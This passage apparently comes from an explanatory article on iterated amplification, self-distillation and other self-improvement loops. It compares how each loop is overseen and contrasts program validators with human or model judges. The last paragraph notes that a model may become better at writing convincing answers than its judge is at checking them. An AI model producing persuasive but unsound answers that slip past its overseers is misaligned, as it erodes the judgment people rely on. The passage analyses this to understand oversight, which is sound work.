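| Book summarisation | People reading the model's summaries of the parts | Summarising one level at a time | Yes, its summaries help people judge the next level | People |
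| RL on checkable tasks | Longer reasoning and repeated attempts | Reasoning that led to correct answers | Yes, it makes the next attempts | A program or known answers |
| Self-distillation | Extra information for the teacher | Behaving as if the information were there | Only if engineers update the teacher | Whoever supplies the information |
| Deep Cogito's version of IDA | Longer reasoning, checking and sampling | The results of the reasoning | Yes, according to the company | Not fully explained |
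| Iterative deployment | Repeated attempts and a filter | Valid solutions from all generations | Yes, it makes the next attempts | A validator, or users outside the laboratory |

When a program can check the answers, the loop doesn't need an overseer who understands them. The Blocksworld validator is as reliable on the fifth generation's plans as on the original model's, just as the rules of Go determined the winner of every game throughout AlphaGo Zero's training. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes bounded self-refinement, whose results people can evaluate, as established industrial practice and treats open-ended self-improvement as a separate category.

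When a person or another model judges the answers, as in book summarisation and Constitutional AI, the judge can fall behind as the model gets better at writing convincing ones. IDA is supposed to prevent this by making each new model part of the overseer. A loop with a reliable validator doesn't need this safeguard, so its success can't show whether IDA would keep H's judgment sound on a question like which transit system a city should build.
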